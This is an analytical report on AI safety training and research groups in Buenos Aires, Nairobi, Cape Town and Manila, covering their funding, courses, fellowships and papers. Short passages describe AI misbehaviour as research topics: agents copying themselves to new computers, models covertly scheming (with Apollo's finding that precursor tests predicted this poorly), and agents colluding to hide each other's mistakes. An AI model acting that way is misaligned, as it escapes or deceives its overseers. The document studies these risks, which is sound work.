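Carro and Mester, who led the debate paper, belong to Frontier Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), a group at the University of Buenos Aires unrelated to Meta's lab of the same abbreviation. BAISH says FAIR works on alignment, existential risk, governance and the evaluation of AI systems. Six of the paper's twelve authors listed FAIR as their affiliation, and two listed BAISH. The debate paper, with its public code and data, is good evidence that FAIR does technical safety research. It doesn't show whether FAIR has a secure budget or anyone working full time on safety.

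The Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) has produced less. BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event* records that 60 people attended the launch on Zoom on 28 June 2025, and cites a similar European network as the inspiration for LANAIS. In its announcement, LANAIS promised a public map and database of people and groups in the region, career guides, occasional events and support for new local chapters. The LANAIS website lists eleven people from six countries, four of them from Brazil.

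BAISH says the network maintains a directory of experts and operates in English, Spanish and Portuguese, so it seems to have delivered at least part of the database. There is little public evidence of the guides and events, which fits the network's "inactive" label in the AISafety.com directory.

Three of the multi-judge paper's four lead authors sit on the LANAIS board. Apart more likely brought them together than LANAIS did, since all three also listed Apart as an affiliation and the paper came out within months of LANAIS's launch.

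### Training people who then leave

The 2026 map of Latin American work on catastrophic risk praises BAISH but criticises the region's training system for mostly sending people elsewhere. They leave because no Latin American university has a permanent technical safety laboratory with academic posts and its own computing power. For the same reason, a weekend project rarely grows into a research programme. BAISH itself aims to place people "locally or abroad", and none of the three employers it names is Argentine.

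The University of Buenos Aires does have some AI safety teaching and research. *Fundamentos modernos de Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (Abriola, 2024) sets out a mostly theoretical university course on how advanced systems form goals and why those goals might conflict with ours. Sergio Abriola teaches in the computing department and advises BAISH. *Internal doctoral fellowship*, from Argentina's national science council, CONICET, records a doctoral place at the computer science institute for work on making models safer by measuring how confident they are in their answers. Public money can therefore reach safety research even without a dedicated budget. Some people would call this work reliability rather than safety. Still, a course, a doctoral student and a group like FAIR are a more promising start than the word "absent" suggests, even if they don't amount to a laboratory.

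The usual reply to this criticism is that people who leave, or who work remotely for foreign employers, still contribute and mentor. The papers give this some support. Carro is also affiliated with the University of Genoa, and one of the debate paper's two senior advisers works at a research institute in Spain, yet nearly all of their co-authors are in Argentina. People who work for foreign employers don't necessarily emigrate, either. The multi-judge paper lists Apart as an affiliation for authors based in Buenos Aires, Bogotá and São Paulo, who had co-authors in Colorado and San Francisco.

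BAISH's grants can't be used for salaries, so its directors have donated the money to pay a part-time operations lead and some community managers. The members BAISH counts as placed in safety jobs include directors, so some of that money may well come from wages paid by foreign employers.

The reply is less convincing about the laboratory. Someone in Oxford can comment on a student's draft, but can't easily hire a postdoc in Buenos Aires, run a computing cluster there or apply for an Argentine research grant. BAISH is run by sixteen volunteers, each with few hours to spare, and says it lacks senior people and time. It also hasn't published how many of its five placed members still live in Argentina or mentor anyone there, so the reply depends on a few known cases.

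Keeping one senior organiser in Buenos Aires would be fairly cheap. At BAISH's rate, a full-time post costs $18,000 for six months, less than a quarter of the AISAR grant. BAISH has asked donors for $27,000 to fund one and a half posts, or $45,000 for two and a half, with the extra person leading work on AI policy. It thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason will be that it couldn't find the right people.

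## Nairobi: the ILINA Program and research on catastrophic risk by Africans

Since about 2022, the ILINA Program has taught Africans about the risks of advanced AI and paid some of them to do research, mostly on law and policy. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and at Harvard, and is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to the Institute for Law & AI (*Cecil Abungu*). While the main papers from Buenos Aires are experiments on language models, ILINA's most ambitious paper covers what governments can do about catastrophic AI risk when no company in their country builds the most advanced models.

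### From effective altruism to AI safety

Like Condor Camp, ILINA started with a wider set of causes. Open Philanthropy gave Abungu $294,000 for a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the distant future, for advanced undergraduates and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. The grant record is undated and doesn't name ILINA, but the description fits. ILINA's call for applicants listed animal welfare and pandemics alongside AI (ILINA Program, 2024). The search-engine summary for *ilinaprogram.org* mentions only AI safety.

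The programme begins with a 12-week seminar. In 2024 students could take it in person in Nairobi or online from anywhere in Africa. The next round was planned for a date that was almost certainly in 2025. Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* lists nine planned classes on AI governance and three on research methods for that round. The first two weeks cover how computers and neural networks work, so students need no technical background. In the third week they discuss whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, why that would be morally bad, and whether people overstate the danger. Later classes cover company safety policies, audits, control of computing power, and legal liability. One liability reading is about a Canadian case in which a passenger sought a refund after an airline's chatbot misinformed him about fares.

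Abungu told students that the examples would come mostly from the United States and the European Union. His paper on why Global South countries should care about advanced AI is optional reading. These choices are reasonable for students who hope to join a fellowship in London or Washington, and most of the laws and company policies worth studying were American or European. But they are less helpful to a future adviser to the Kenyan government.

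Recent graduates could also apply for the fellowship. In 2024, fellows took the seminar and then worked on a mentored project for at least 20 hours a week from September to November. They received $3,500, or about $15 per hour excluding seminar time, which is twice the rate in Buenos Aires. They worked remotely, with some optional in-person meetings, according to One Health and Development Initiative's *Application Open for ILINA Fellowship 2024*. For 2026, applicants to the *Junior Research Fellowship* could choose a governance or a technical track.

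Alumni have gone on to GovAI's research fellowship, an animal advocacy course and the AI Futures Fellowship, the Mexico City programme that has since closed. Grace Chege, then a junior research scholar at ILINA, represented Africa at a webinar held by Brookings (2025), an American think tank, for its project on AI safety and the "global majority". These examples show that ILINA can get people into well-known programmes, but how often it does so is unclear without a count of everyone who took the seminar or fellowship.

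### Asking for $12,000 stipends

ILINA asked for funding on Manifund to pay each junior research fellow $12,000, more than three times the 2024 amount, and to cover travel to conferences. It wanted to match what other fellowships on existential risk from AI pay. The request makes sense if ILINA wants to keep its best applicants, since a graduate who can earn much more for similar work in London has a reason to leave Nairobi.

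It is unclear how much the appeal raised. At one point it was $79,950 short of its goal, which could mean it had raised $50 of $80,000 or about $20,000 of $100,000. It probably raised some money, since Abungu asked how to have the funds sent to BERI, which handles ILINA's grants. The shortfall would have paid six fellows and left about $8,000 for travel.

One commenter on Manifund supported the appeal as a bet on the founder, whose work he already knew. Small donors often decide this way because they have little other information. This practice favours an organiser with a post at Cambridge over one whom nobody in the main hubs has met.

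Open Philanthropy's $294,000 grant is the only other one on public record that clearly fits ILINA. Open Philanthropy gave Condor Camp more than three times as much.

### Can a bystander affect the outcome?

In *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) challenge the assumption that countries outside the United States, China and Europe can do little about catastrophic AI risk. They found that research on governing this risk mostly ignored these countries. One of their examples is a job advert in which Open Philanthropy, Abungu's funder, preferred candidates who knew policy in the United States, the EU, Britain or China.

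They are concerned with "highly capable AI", meaning systems that outperform the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans, and have strategic awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what the systems themselves could do with more power. They assume the reader already finds it plausible that such a system could pursue the wrong goals and cause a global catastrophe, and they ask who can influence whether anyone builds one.

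Abungu and colleagues start with the places where companies train models. If more computing power makes models more capable, a government with enough of it on its territory can set conditions for its use. India had 18 state-built supercomputers in 2023, four of them among the world's 500 fastest. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there over ten years. Companies don't need to train a model near its users, and Abungu and colleagues think data-protection laws might even force them to train models in the countries that supply the data.

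Some of this evidence is weak. The paper treats 10 megawatts as enough for a site that could train the most capable models, but that threshold dates from 2023 and is now far too low. The paper cites the 10-megawatt solar farm that supplies Amazon's South African data centre as evidence that the centre reaches this threshold, but a solar farm's capacity doesn't measure how much computing happens on the site. Companies had also preferred to train models close to home, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in Iowa. The Indian plans are better evidence because they are much larger.

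Abungu and colleagues suggest that India could open its public supercomputers only to developers who report large training runs and pause them if a model shows dangerous abilities and signs of misalignment. Private owners of supercomputers would have to check who their customers were. Governments could inspect data centres that American companies use at random and set high penalties for failing to report. But they concede that American regulation would probably remain the main restraint on these companies. India would mostly help enforce American rules, and a company that disliked the inspections could try to rent computers elsewhere.

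### Raters and downloadable models

The second argument is about the people who help train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), workers compare a model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers then train a second model to predict those choices, and use its scores to reward the first model for good answers. Much of this feedback comes from workers in poorer countries, where wages are low. OpenAI, for example, hired Sama, a company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, to label data. Sama reportedly paid its Kenyan labellers about $13 to $16 a day.

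Abungu and colleagues propose higher minimum wages, compulsory psychological support and higher taxes on labelling companies. These would make RLHF more expensive, and so make highly capable AI harder to build. Lenders and aid donors could reward governments for taking the economic risk.

This is the least convincing of their proposals. They admit that leading AI companies may just pay more. RLHF is also a safety technique, so a company under cost pressure might do less of it, or replace human raters with AI ones, and release the model anyway. The paper assumes that companies won't release badly misaligned models, but if that is true, there is less need for the policy. A country that acted alone would also risk losing the work to its neighbours. Better wages and support are still worth having for the workers' sake, as the paper says, but that is a separate reason for the policy.

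The third argument concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Abungu and colleagues discuss Vicuna, a small model trained on 70,000 of ChatGPT's conversations with users. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers at 92 percent of the quality of ChatGPT's. More targeted tests showed that such copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style and still knew much less than ChatGPT. Another small model, Orca, came closer by learning from a larger model's explanations as well as its answers.

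If developers release highly capable models in this way, people in India or Singapore could make equally capable but less safe versions of them. Abungu and colleagues propose that those who alter the most advanced models assess the risks and report them to a government agency. If an altered model rivalled the original, its release would have to be controlled, and in severe cases its developer would need official approval. They concede that this requires efficient, well-funded regulators, which most of these countries lack, but reply that India and Singapore manage to enforce their tax laws.

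Tax inspectors have an easier job, though, because companies leave records of sales and wages, whereas someone can alter a downloaded model on a few rented chips without telling anyone. Even if one country regulates this well, a determined developer elsewhere can download the same model. The argument supports including countries outside the main hubs in an international agreement, but it gives any one of them little power on its own.

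### Climate and medicine as precedents

The fourth argument is about diplomacy. Abungu and colleagues give several cases in which poorer countries changed international rules. In one of the two most detailed, India insisted before the 2015 Paris climate agreement that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should make the deepest emissions cuts. The agreement says developed countries should take the lead with economy-wide targets, and only encourages developing countries to move towards them.

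The other case is about patents on medicines. A 1990s trade agreement required countries to protect patents for at least 20 years, while HIV was killing large numbers of people in South Africa and elsewhere. African governments, led by South Africa, argued that public health should come before patents. In 2001, members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries with no drug industry import cheaper copies made under these licenses.

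Based on these cases, Abungu and colleagues also warn that if governments in Africa and Asia come to believe that highly capable AI is essential for development, they may oppose strict international rules and relax their own labour and privacy laws to attract AI companies. The paper therefore recommends including these countries in negotiations from the beginning and training their officials on the risks of AI as well as the benefits.

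The precedents support the warning better than the hope. In both cases poorer countries used their influence to loosen rules that restricted them, whereas preventing an AI catastrophe would mean tightening rules, mainly on companies in rich countries. South Africa's campaign for nuclear disarmament, another of the paper's examples, is a closer precedent, but South Africa was unusually credible because it had already built nuclear weapons and given them up. No African country has a frontier AI laboratory, so none could gain similar credibility by closing one.

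In reply to the general complaint about power, the paper argues that even if none of these countries can ever build highly capable AI, excluding them could anger citizens of rich countries, many of whom have family ties to the excluded places. That would be a political problem for the negotiators, but it wouldn't give anyone in Nairobi a say over how a laboratory in San Francisco trains its models.

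The argument is strongest for India, which has the computing plans, the programmers and the diplomatic influence. It is much weaker for Kenya, whose main role in the paper is to supply cheap labour. Countries acting together would have more influence, and the paper mentions coalitions, but most of its domestic proposals are for individual governments.

### What ILINA wants applicants to study

Two ILINA Program documents show how its priorities for governance research have changed. *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* lists six, and *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, probably written for the 2026 round, lists seven.

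| Subject | 2025 list | ILINA 5.0 list |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to governments | How to make Global South governments more concerned about existential risk | How African policymakers should govern AI, using test results and data on its effects in their countries |
| Influence abroad | How Global South governments and people can steer AI development towards safety | How Global South countries can adapt EU law and shape its effects on them |
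| Misuse | Preventing large biological attacks | Testing for biological and chemical hazards, manipulation, surveillance, censorship and misuse in areas such as healthcare |
| Law | Using existing law to prevent catastrophic or existential risks | Whistleblowers, AI agents and liability for harm |
| Threats | Any catastrophic or existential risk from highly capable AI | Harms specific to the Global South that would not occur without frontier AI |

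The word "existential" appears in three of the six items for 2025 and nowhere in the later list. "Catastrophic" appears once in the later list, in a question about how whistleblower law should treat unlikely but very large disasters. In 2025 ILINA wanted research on how to persuade governments to worry about such risks, but in the later list it assumes that African policymakers already want AI policy and asks for research that tells them what to do. It has mostly dropped the broad question of how poorer countries might influence AI development, although the item on EU law still covers part of it.

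ILINA still wants legal research, work on biological attacks and policies that serve AI safety. Its item on threats excludes harms that could happen without the most advanced systems, so it hasn't fully adopted the broad sense of safety. But a researcher in Nairobi who studies election deepfakes would have struggled to fit their work into the 2025 list and could now propose a project on manipulation.

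The geographic focus has also changed. For the 2025 fellowship, the ILINA Program excluded China and the "Asian Tigers" from its definition of the Global South. The Tigers include Singapore, one of the two countries that Abungu, Malonza and Adan had named as most likely to matter. The later list puts Africa first.

ILINA gives no reason for these changes, and the two lists are not quite comparable. The first item for 2025 accepted any idea from a longer document, so applicants had more freedom than the other five items suggest. Both lists also describe what ILINA hoped to receive, which may differ from what fellows later wrote.

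### Making the case to African governments

The 2025 list matches what Abungu was writing about around then. Abungu was the lead author of *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The paper has about eight pages on reasons for concern and about two on recommendations.

Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) make more specific recommendations in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*. They expect the risks of advanced AI to harm Africa disproportionately, and argue that the continent needs its own experts to address those risks and play a larger role in international negotiations. As a first step, they propose that the Africa AI Council set up a temporary advisory working group. This is a modest request that doesn't depend on having power over AI companies.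 For example, a government can use good advice when it buys an AI system for its hospitals, even if it has no influence on how the developer trained it.

ILINA's website also links to the Brookings essay *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries*, which defines open access broadly, from models that people can download to those they can only use through a company's online service. Outsiders can test both kinds for dangerous behaviour, but they usually need to download a model to make it safer.

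The essay treats access to models as a possible way for Africans to take part in safety research, while the 2023 paper treats open models mainly as a danger. Both can be right, because the access that lets a student in Nairobi make a model safer also lets someone else remove its safeguards. Anyone advising an African government on open models would have to weigh the benefit to safety research against the risk of misuse. So far, the harm from restricting access is easier to see, because local researchers have few other ways to study advanced models.

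Abungu is an author of most of the papers discussed here, and he co-wrote the white paper on the University of Cape Town's page. As with BAISH's publications, this makes it hard to judge what a typical fellow produces.

### AI Safety East Africa

AI Safety East Africa is a neighbouring group with much less money. Kyalo reports in *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* that the group's volunteers taught introductory courses on technical safety and governance to 40 people in 2025, and that 22 finished. The learners came from Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. Kyalo mentions seven countries elsewhere in the same appeal but names only these six.

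More than 150 people applied, but the group turned most of them away because it had too few volunteers to teach them. Kyalo doesn't say why 18 participants dropped out. Several of those who stayed started research projects that the group couldn't afford to help them finish.

The group had no outside funding in 2025. Its co-founders paid the costs themselves, which Kyalo says they can't keep doing. In early 2026 she asked donors on Manifund for $5,000 to finish the projects, run local workshops and make small research grants. That is less than half of one stipend in ILINA's appeal. The minimum was $500, enough to maintain the group's communication tools and basic administration. Twenty-nine days before the 28 February deadline, nobody had offered anything. There is no public sign that the group received money later, though it may have.

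The two organisations do different jobs, which partly justifies the gap in their funding. ILINA selects a few people and can point to papers and to alumni in known fellowships, while AI Safety East Africa had only a year of introductory courses to show. But AI Safety East Africa's projects are unfinished partly because it has no money, and without finished projects it will struggle to convince a donor. Finding out whether the projects were any good would have cost only $5,000.

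## Cape Town: an international fellowship and a university centre

AI Safety South Africa, a group in Cape Town, has had far more success with funders than AI Safety East Africa. Its appeal on Manifund lists $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general support and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute. In early 2026 the group ran a three-month research fellowship for ten people from eight countries. A few months earlier, the University of Cape Town (UCT) had used Canadian and British development money to open an AI safety centre, which focuses on a very different set of risks.

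### Courses, and a research award from Britain

The Cape Town community began partly among students. Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* lists a 2023 talk by Benjamin Sturgeon, who is now strategic director of AI Safety South Africa. That organisation's executive director, Leo Hyams, earlier described himself as a co-founder of AI Safety Cape Town, which helped run the 2024 student camp and seems to be the same group under an older name.

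In mid-2025 AI Safety South Africa offered 12-week courses on alignment and on governance, both online and in Cape Town, Stellenbosch, Johannesburg and Pretoria. A third course, on the economic impact of AI, took 10 weeks. Two of the group's introductory courses had more than 100 participants each, compared with about seven in a typical Buenos Aires course. Probably far fewer people stay involved. Fifteen people went to the group's *Community Update & Lightning Talks* at the end of 2025, though some course participants would have lived too far away to come. Members spoke there about the EU's AI Act and about steering a language model by editing its internal workings.

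The British award is unusual among the funding covered so far because it pays for research that a government wants done. The AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to researchers anywhere in the world. The $134,000 award, about £100,000, is well within that range. It makes up just over half of the $251,000 from the two funders, so AI Safety South Africa depends less on Open Philanthropy's continued support than Condor Camp did.

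### Predicting long tasks from short ones

The award is for the "science of evals", or research on how to test models. One difficulty is that the most worrying abilities take many steps to use. An agent that could copy itself to new computers and keep itself running would have to plan, notice its mistakes and try again. Evaluators would ideally give it a long, realistic task, but such tasks are expensive to build and run, and comparing the results with human performance means paying people to do the tasks too. Long tasks also mix many skills, so evaluators can't tell from a low score which skill is missing or how soon a new model might acquire it.

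Brown, Du Toit, Hyams and a fourth author looked for a cheaper method in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, which they presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025. They hypothesised that success on long tasks depends on simpler abilities, including persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and designed small tests of these abilities, which they call proxies. A program generates each test, so a new version costs almost nothing. They then compared agents' scores on the proxies with their scores on SWE-bench, a much harder test in which agents fix real faults in software.

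Agents' scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of r = 0.95 with their SWE-bench scores. A straight line fitted to the adaptability scores therefore accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in SWE-bench scores. Three other proxies had correlations above 0.8. One proxy took about ten steps and still correlated strongly with many tests that take hundreds.

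The team also used the proxies to predict how agents would score on SWE-bench. The predictions were right, but their error bars were so large that a wide range of scores would have matched them.

Even a correlation of 0.95 is weak evidence that adaptability is what makes an agent good at long tasks. Stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on two unrelated tests will rise together if the models differ enough in strength. Picking the best of several proxies raises the correlation further. A more demanding check would be to predict the scores of unreleased models, or to compare models of similar overall ability. Brown and colleagues call their results preliminary and want to test more models.

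*PACE* (2026) relies on a similar assumption, that agents' performance draws on abilities that cheaper tests already measure, but it selects questions from existing tests that don't involve agents. However, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* that its precursor tests did not predict scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, reliably enough for high-stakes decisions. Apollo advises evaluators to measure the dangerous ability directly wherever they can. Its test suite was small, and scheming may be harder to predict than software repair, but scheming is closer to what safety researchers fear.

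It therefore makes sense to use a ten-step proxy as an alarm. A developer could run it on every new version of a model and order the expensive tests when the score jumps. On present evidence, it would be a mistake to treat a low score as proof of safety and skip those tests.

The paper also gives a rare view of how someone enters the field in South Africa. Jaco Du Toit has a master's in computer science from Stellenbosch. He began a BlueDot Impact course in September 2024, went to the student camp that November, worked on tests for the British institute's bounty programme from January and joined this project in March. No single step accounts for his entry into the field, and he was already taking the BlueDot course when he went to the camp.

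### Cooperative AI, and ten places for a thousand applicants

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship ran from January to April 2026. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with one another and with people. It also covers cases where AI systems cooperate too well, for example when two agents that should check each other's work agree to hide their mistakes. UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) gave applicants three themes:

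- multi-agent safety, which includes preventing collusion between AI systems
- gradual disempowerment, the worry that people will slowly lose influence as they hand over more decisions to AI
- AI tools that help people solve problems together

AI Safety South Africa ran the programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a funder of research in this area, set the programme's direction and found mentors. More than 1,000 people applied, and about one in 100 got in.

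Each fellow received $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and help with travel. The group put the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow and published the budget in percentages, which convert as follows.

| Item | Share | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 |
| Research managers' salaries | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fiscal sponsorship | 8% | $1,640 |
| Buffer | 6% | $1,230 |
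| Travel | 5% | $1,025 |
| Other overhead | 4% | $820 |
| Meals | 4% | $820 |
| Retreat | 3% | $615 |
| Computing | 2% | $410 |
| Office space | 2% | $410 |
| Memorabilia | 1% | $205 |
| Total | 100% | $20,500 |

Ashgro, a registered organisation, receives and manages AI Safety South Africa's grants for a fee, an arrangement known as fiscal sponsorship. The fee is $1,640 per fellow, four times the computing budget, although a company also donated computing time.

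The real cost was probably higher than $20,500, because the budget leaves out mentors' pay and the salaries of the group's staff other than research managers. The mentors' universities and companies presumably pay them, and the Open Philanthropy grant likely covers some of the staff salaries.

The Cape Town fellowship cost about $39 per hour of research, compared with $25 for a scholarship in Buenos Aires. Both involved about 520 hours of work, over three months full-time in Cape Town and six months half-time in Buenos Aires. Over half of the difference in cost came from bringing people to Cape Town. Without accommodation, travel, meals and the retreat, the fellowship would have cost $31 per hour. The stipend was also higher, at about $17 an hour compared with $7 in Buenos Aires, which more than accounts for the rest of the difference. The remaining costs per hour were therefore lower in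 Cape Town.

When the group appealed for funding on Manifund, it had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. That was enough for six fellows, but the organisers wanted 12 to 15. Ten fellows would have cost about $205,000 at the budgeted rate, so the organisers must have raised about $75,000 more or spent less than planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later became a funder too and may have covered much of the gap.

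### Habermolt: sending an AI agent to the meeting

The fellowship's best-documented project lets AI agents take part in public discussions on behalf of people who don't have time. In earlier systems, an AI mediator summarised people's views and proposed a statement that most could accept, but participants still had to read, write and come back as the discussion moved on. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where agents do this work for them, then studied what went wrong.

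A user's agent first interviews them and saves what it learns in a text file, its "memory". It checks for new discussions at intervals the user chooses. If it judges that it knows enough about the user's views on a topic, it joins and writes an opinion for them. It may also propose a statement for the whole group, and it ranks all the statements agents have proposed. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, picks the winner. The user can correct any of this later, and the website recalculates the result.

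By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions. Low and colleagues looked first at whether the agents sounded like different people. They converted each opinion into numbers that represent its meaning and measured how similar opinions in the same discussion were, with 1 as the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had interviewed its user about the topic beforehand. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

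Agents with longer memories, containing more text about their users, wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more alike. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the sameness doesn't seem to be specific to one model. The most likely explanation is that a language model with little information gives its default view of the topic.

Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users chose whether to have one, which weakens the comparison. People who choose to be interviewed about a subject probably already have stronger and more unusual opinions about it. Randomly assigning users to an interview would settle this. Varied opinions may also be inaccurate, so it would help to ask users whether the agent got their opinions right.

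In a second experiment, Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's voting system with nine other ways of producing a group statement, using ten discussions. Two language models scored how well each statement represented the participants, measured as the share of comparisons it won against a basic AI summary. They also rated how easily a policymaker could act on each statement, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Represents participants (GPT judge) | Represents participants (Claude judge) | Actionable (GPT judge) | Actionable (Claude judge) |
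|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's voting | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One AI summary, told to be specific | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representing everyone and being specific, since a statement that names a deadline or a responsible official will lose some supporters. This is plausible, but only the GPT judge's scores give it much support. In the Claude judge's scores, the specific summary represented people nearly as well as Habermolt's winner and was almost twice as actionable. The size of the trade-off is unknown, because there were ten discussions, the two judges disagreed this much and there were no human ratings.

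The most worrying finding, which doesn't rely on a judge, is that only eight of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked, even though the site sends a weekly email pointing to something the agent did. Correcting an agent's memory also doesn't change its earlier contributions, so the most active agents leave the most errors behind. A government that consulted the public this way could report broad participation while counting many opinions that the participants had never read.

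Another fellow, Omer Ebead, worked on a benchmark that tests whether agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents. An agent booking a doctor's appointment, for example, may need to describe its user's symptoms to the clinic's agent, but shouldn't mention them to an employer's agent when rescheduling a meeting. A rule against all sharing would make the agent useless, so the benchmark has to reward judgement. Akash Kundu studied whether models cooperate more with models they take to be similar to themselves. The idea is that an agent facing a near-copy can expect it to make the same choice, which makes cheating less attractive.

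### Who got the places

The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the ten fellows' countries as South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland, but does not say how many came from each. Since each country had at least one fellow, between two and four of the ten were from Africa, and between five and seven were from the Global South as defined here.

The foundation names eight mentors, from institutions including MIT, Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. None has a listed post in Africa. The research managers, who supported fellows from week to week, were more local. One of them, the UCT doctoral student Claude Formanek, co-authored the Habermolt paper.

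*Announcing the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025) invited applicants to join a "global cohort", and opening a path for African researchers was one of several aims in the organisers' funding appeal. They also wanted to make Cape Town a cheaper alternative to the main hubs and help people who struggle to get visas elsewhere.

A mixed cohort has practical advantages. A South African fellow who spends three months beside researchers from Singapore and Brazil makes contacts abroad, and many jobs in the field come through contacts. Well-known mentors may be more willing to give their time to a programme that selects from the whole world. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which exists to advance one research subject, might not have offered $100,000 for a programme limited to one continent. Hyams said afterwards that the fellowship had proved the group could run "world-class programmes from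 Cape Town", and such a reputation could attract later grants.

The case for giving scarce places to Africans starts with the fact that they have few alternatives, while an American or Swiss researcher can apply to programmes close to home. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* argues that advanced AI is reaching African countries while their researchers and civil servants know almost nothing about AI safety. Visiting fellows may also leave when the programme ends and take what they learned with them. At the budgeted rate, the six or more places for people from outside Africa cost at least $123,000, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's whole grant to AI Safety South Africa.

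The fellowship also benefited some local researchers who weren't fellows. In March, the fellows presented their work at Stellenbosch University, and staff of the Policy Innovation Lab presented theirs, including a study of how to adapt models to African settings by examining the models' internal workings. More than 80 guests came to the closing event at UCT.

The argument for a mixed cohort justifies including some foreign fellows, but it doesn't require a majority of them. The organisers said the applicants included Africans who had already published at leading machine-learning conferences, so reserving half the places for Africans probably wouldn't have lowered the quality much. It would also have kept the contacts and the mentors. Pairing each foreign mentor with a supervisor at an African university would help too, because the supervisor would still be there for the next cohort.

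### The African Hub

The university's centre has a more clearly African purpose. UCT and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office pay for it through the AI4D programme. So the British government supports both efforts in Cape Town, through one department that wants better tests of advanced models and another that funds development.

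Jonathan Shock, who directs the UCT AI Initiative, leads the Hub with Rachel Adams of the Global Center. At the launch, Shock said that existential risks were important but had received most of the attention (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). He wanted urgent research on election disinformation, AI-driven surveillance and the labour market in African societies. He also argued that tools built for Africa's varied languages and conditions might prove more robust elsewhere. If he is right, foreign developers would have a reason to care about the work, but his claim is so far a prediction.

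The Hub's first large research project concerns harms to women and girls, such as AI-generated sexual images. According to the Global Center on AI Governance's *GCG Annual Report* (2026), researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and use what they hear to build a classification and a register of such harms. Regulators could use a register to see which harms recur and which ones existing laws don't cover. Its quality will depend on who attends the meetings, since people without ties to a community organisation may never report what happened to them.

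The Hub's training is also built around the university, whereas the fellowship relied on a short visit. The UCT AI Initiative plans two courses at honours level, which in South Africa is a year of study after a first degree. One covers African AI safety, peace and security, and the other is technical and based in mathematics. The Initiative lists research opportunities for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. It also plans free online material, workshops on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and a curriculum in AI diplomacy for African policymakers. A university course takes longer to set up than a fellowship, but it can continue after a grant ends if the department keeps teaching it.

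The UCT AI Initiative has set modest formal targets for the project. It aims to produce at least six publications, train at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries, and influence policy in at least two African countries. Policy influence will be the hardest to verify, because a ministry that consults the Hub might have changed its policy anyway.

A year after its launch, the Hub has less finished work than the fellowship, which produced the Habermolt paper within about two months of closing. The white paper on an African agenda for AI safety came before the partnership, so it doesn't count as the Hub's work. But the Hub is only a third of the way through its three-year plan, and meetings with community groups take longer than experiments on a website. A notice beside UCT AI Initiative's *Google grant boosts UCT's AI-driven scientific breakthroughs* advertises a master's fellowship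 on mapping AI harms in African settings, which runs from 2026 to 2028, so some results are at least a year away.

Shock was involved in both programmes. The fellowship's organisers named him as one of two UCT affiliates, and his AI Initiative provided university support and advertised the places. The organisers hoped that the fellows' research would help set the Hub's direction. There is little sign of this yet, since the Hub's current projects record harms to people, while most of the fellows studied how AI agents behave towards one another. The planned technical honours course is the most likely place for these two kinds of research to come together. It could also produce applicants for any future fellowship who already live in Cape Town and would not need flights or housing.

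## New groups in South and Southeast Asia

WhiteBox Research ran the best-documented training programme in South and Southeast Asia, which has probably closed. It began teaching mechanistic interpretability to beginners in Manila in 2024, with part-time staff and mentors abroad. Newer groups in the region mostly work on policy, and the only evidence that several of them exist is a web page or an event notice.

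### Why Manila, and why one subject

Brian Tan, one of WhiteBox's founders, had earlier helped start the effective altruism group in the Philippines. That group at first advised Filipinos against technical careers in AI safety because it thought they would need a doctorate from a top university abroad. Tan and his co-founders started WhiteBox in August 2023 because they thought bright undergraduates could begin without one.

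The founders argued in their proposal, *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, that most introductory courses cover too many topics, and that a group could get further by studying one in depth. They chose interpretability partly because it gives quick feedback. A student who thinks she has found the part of a model that does a certain job can alter that part and see within minutes whether the model behaves differently.

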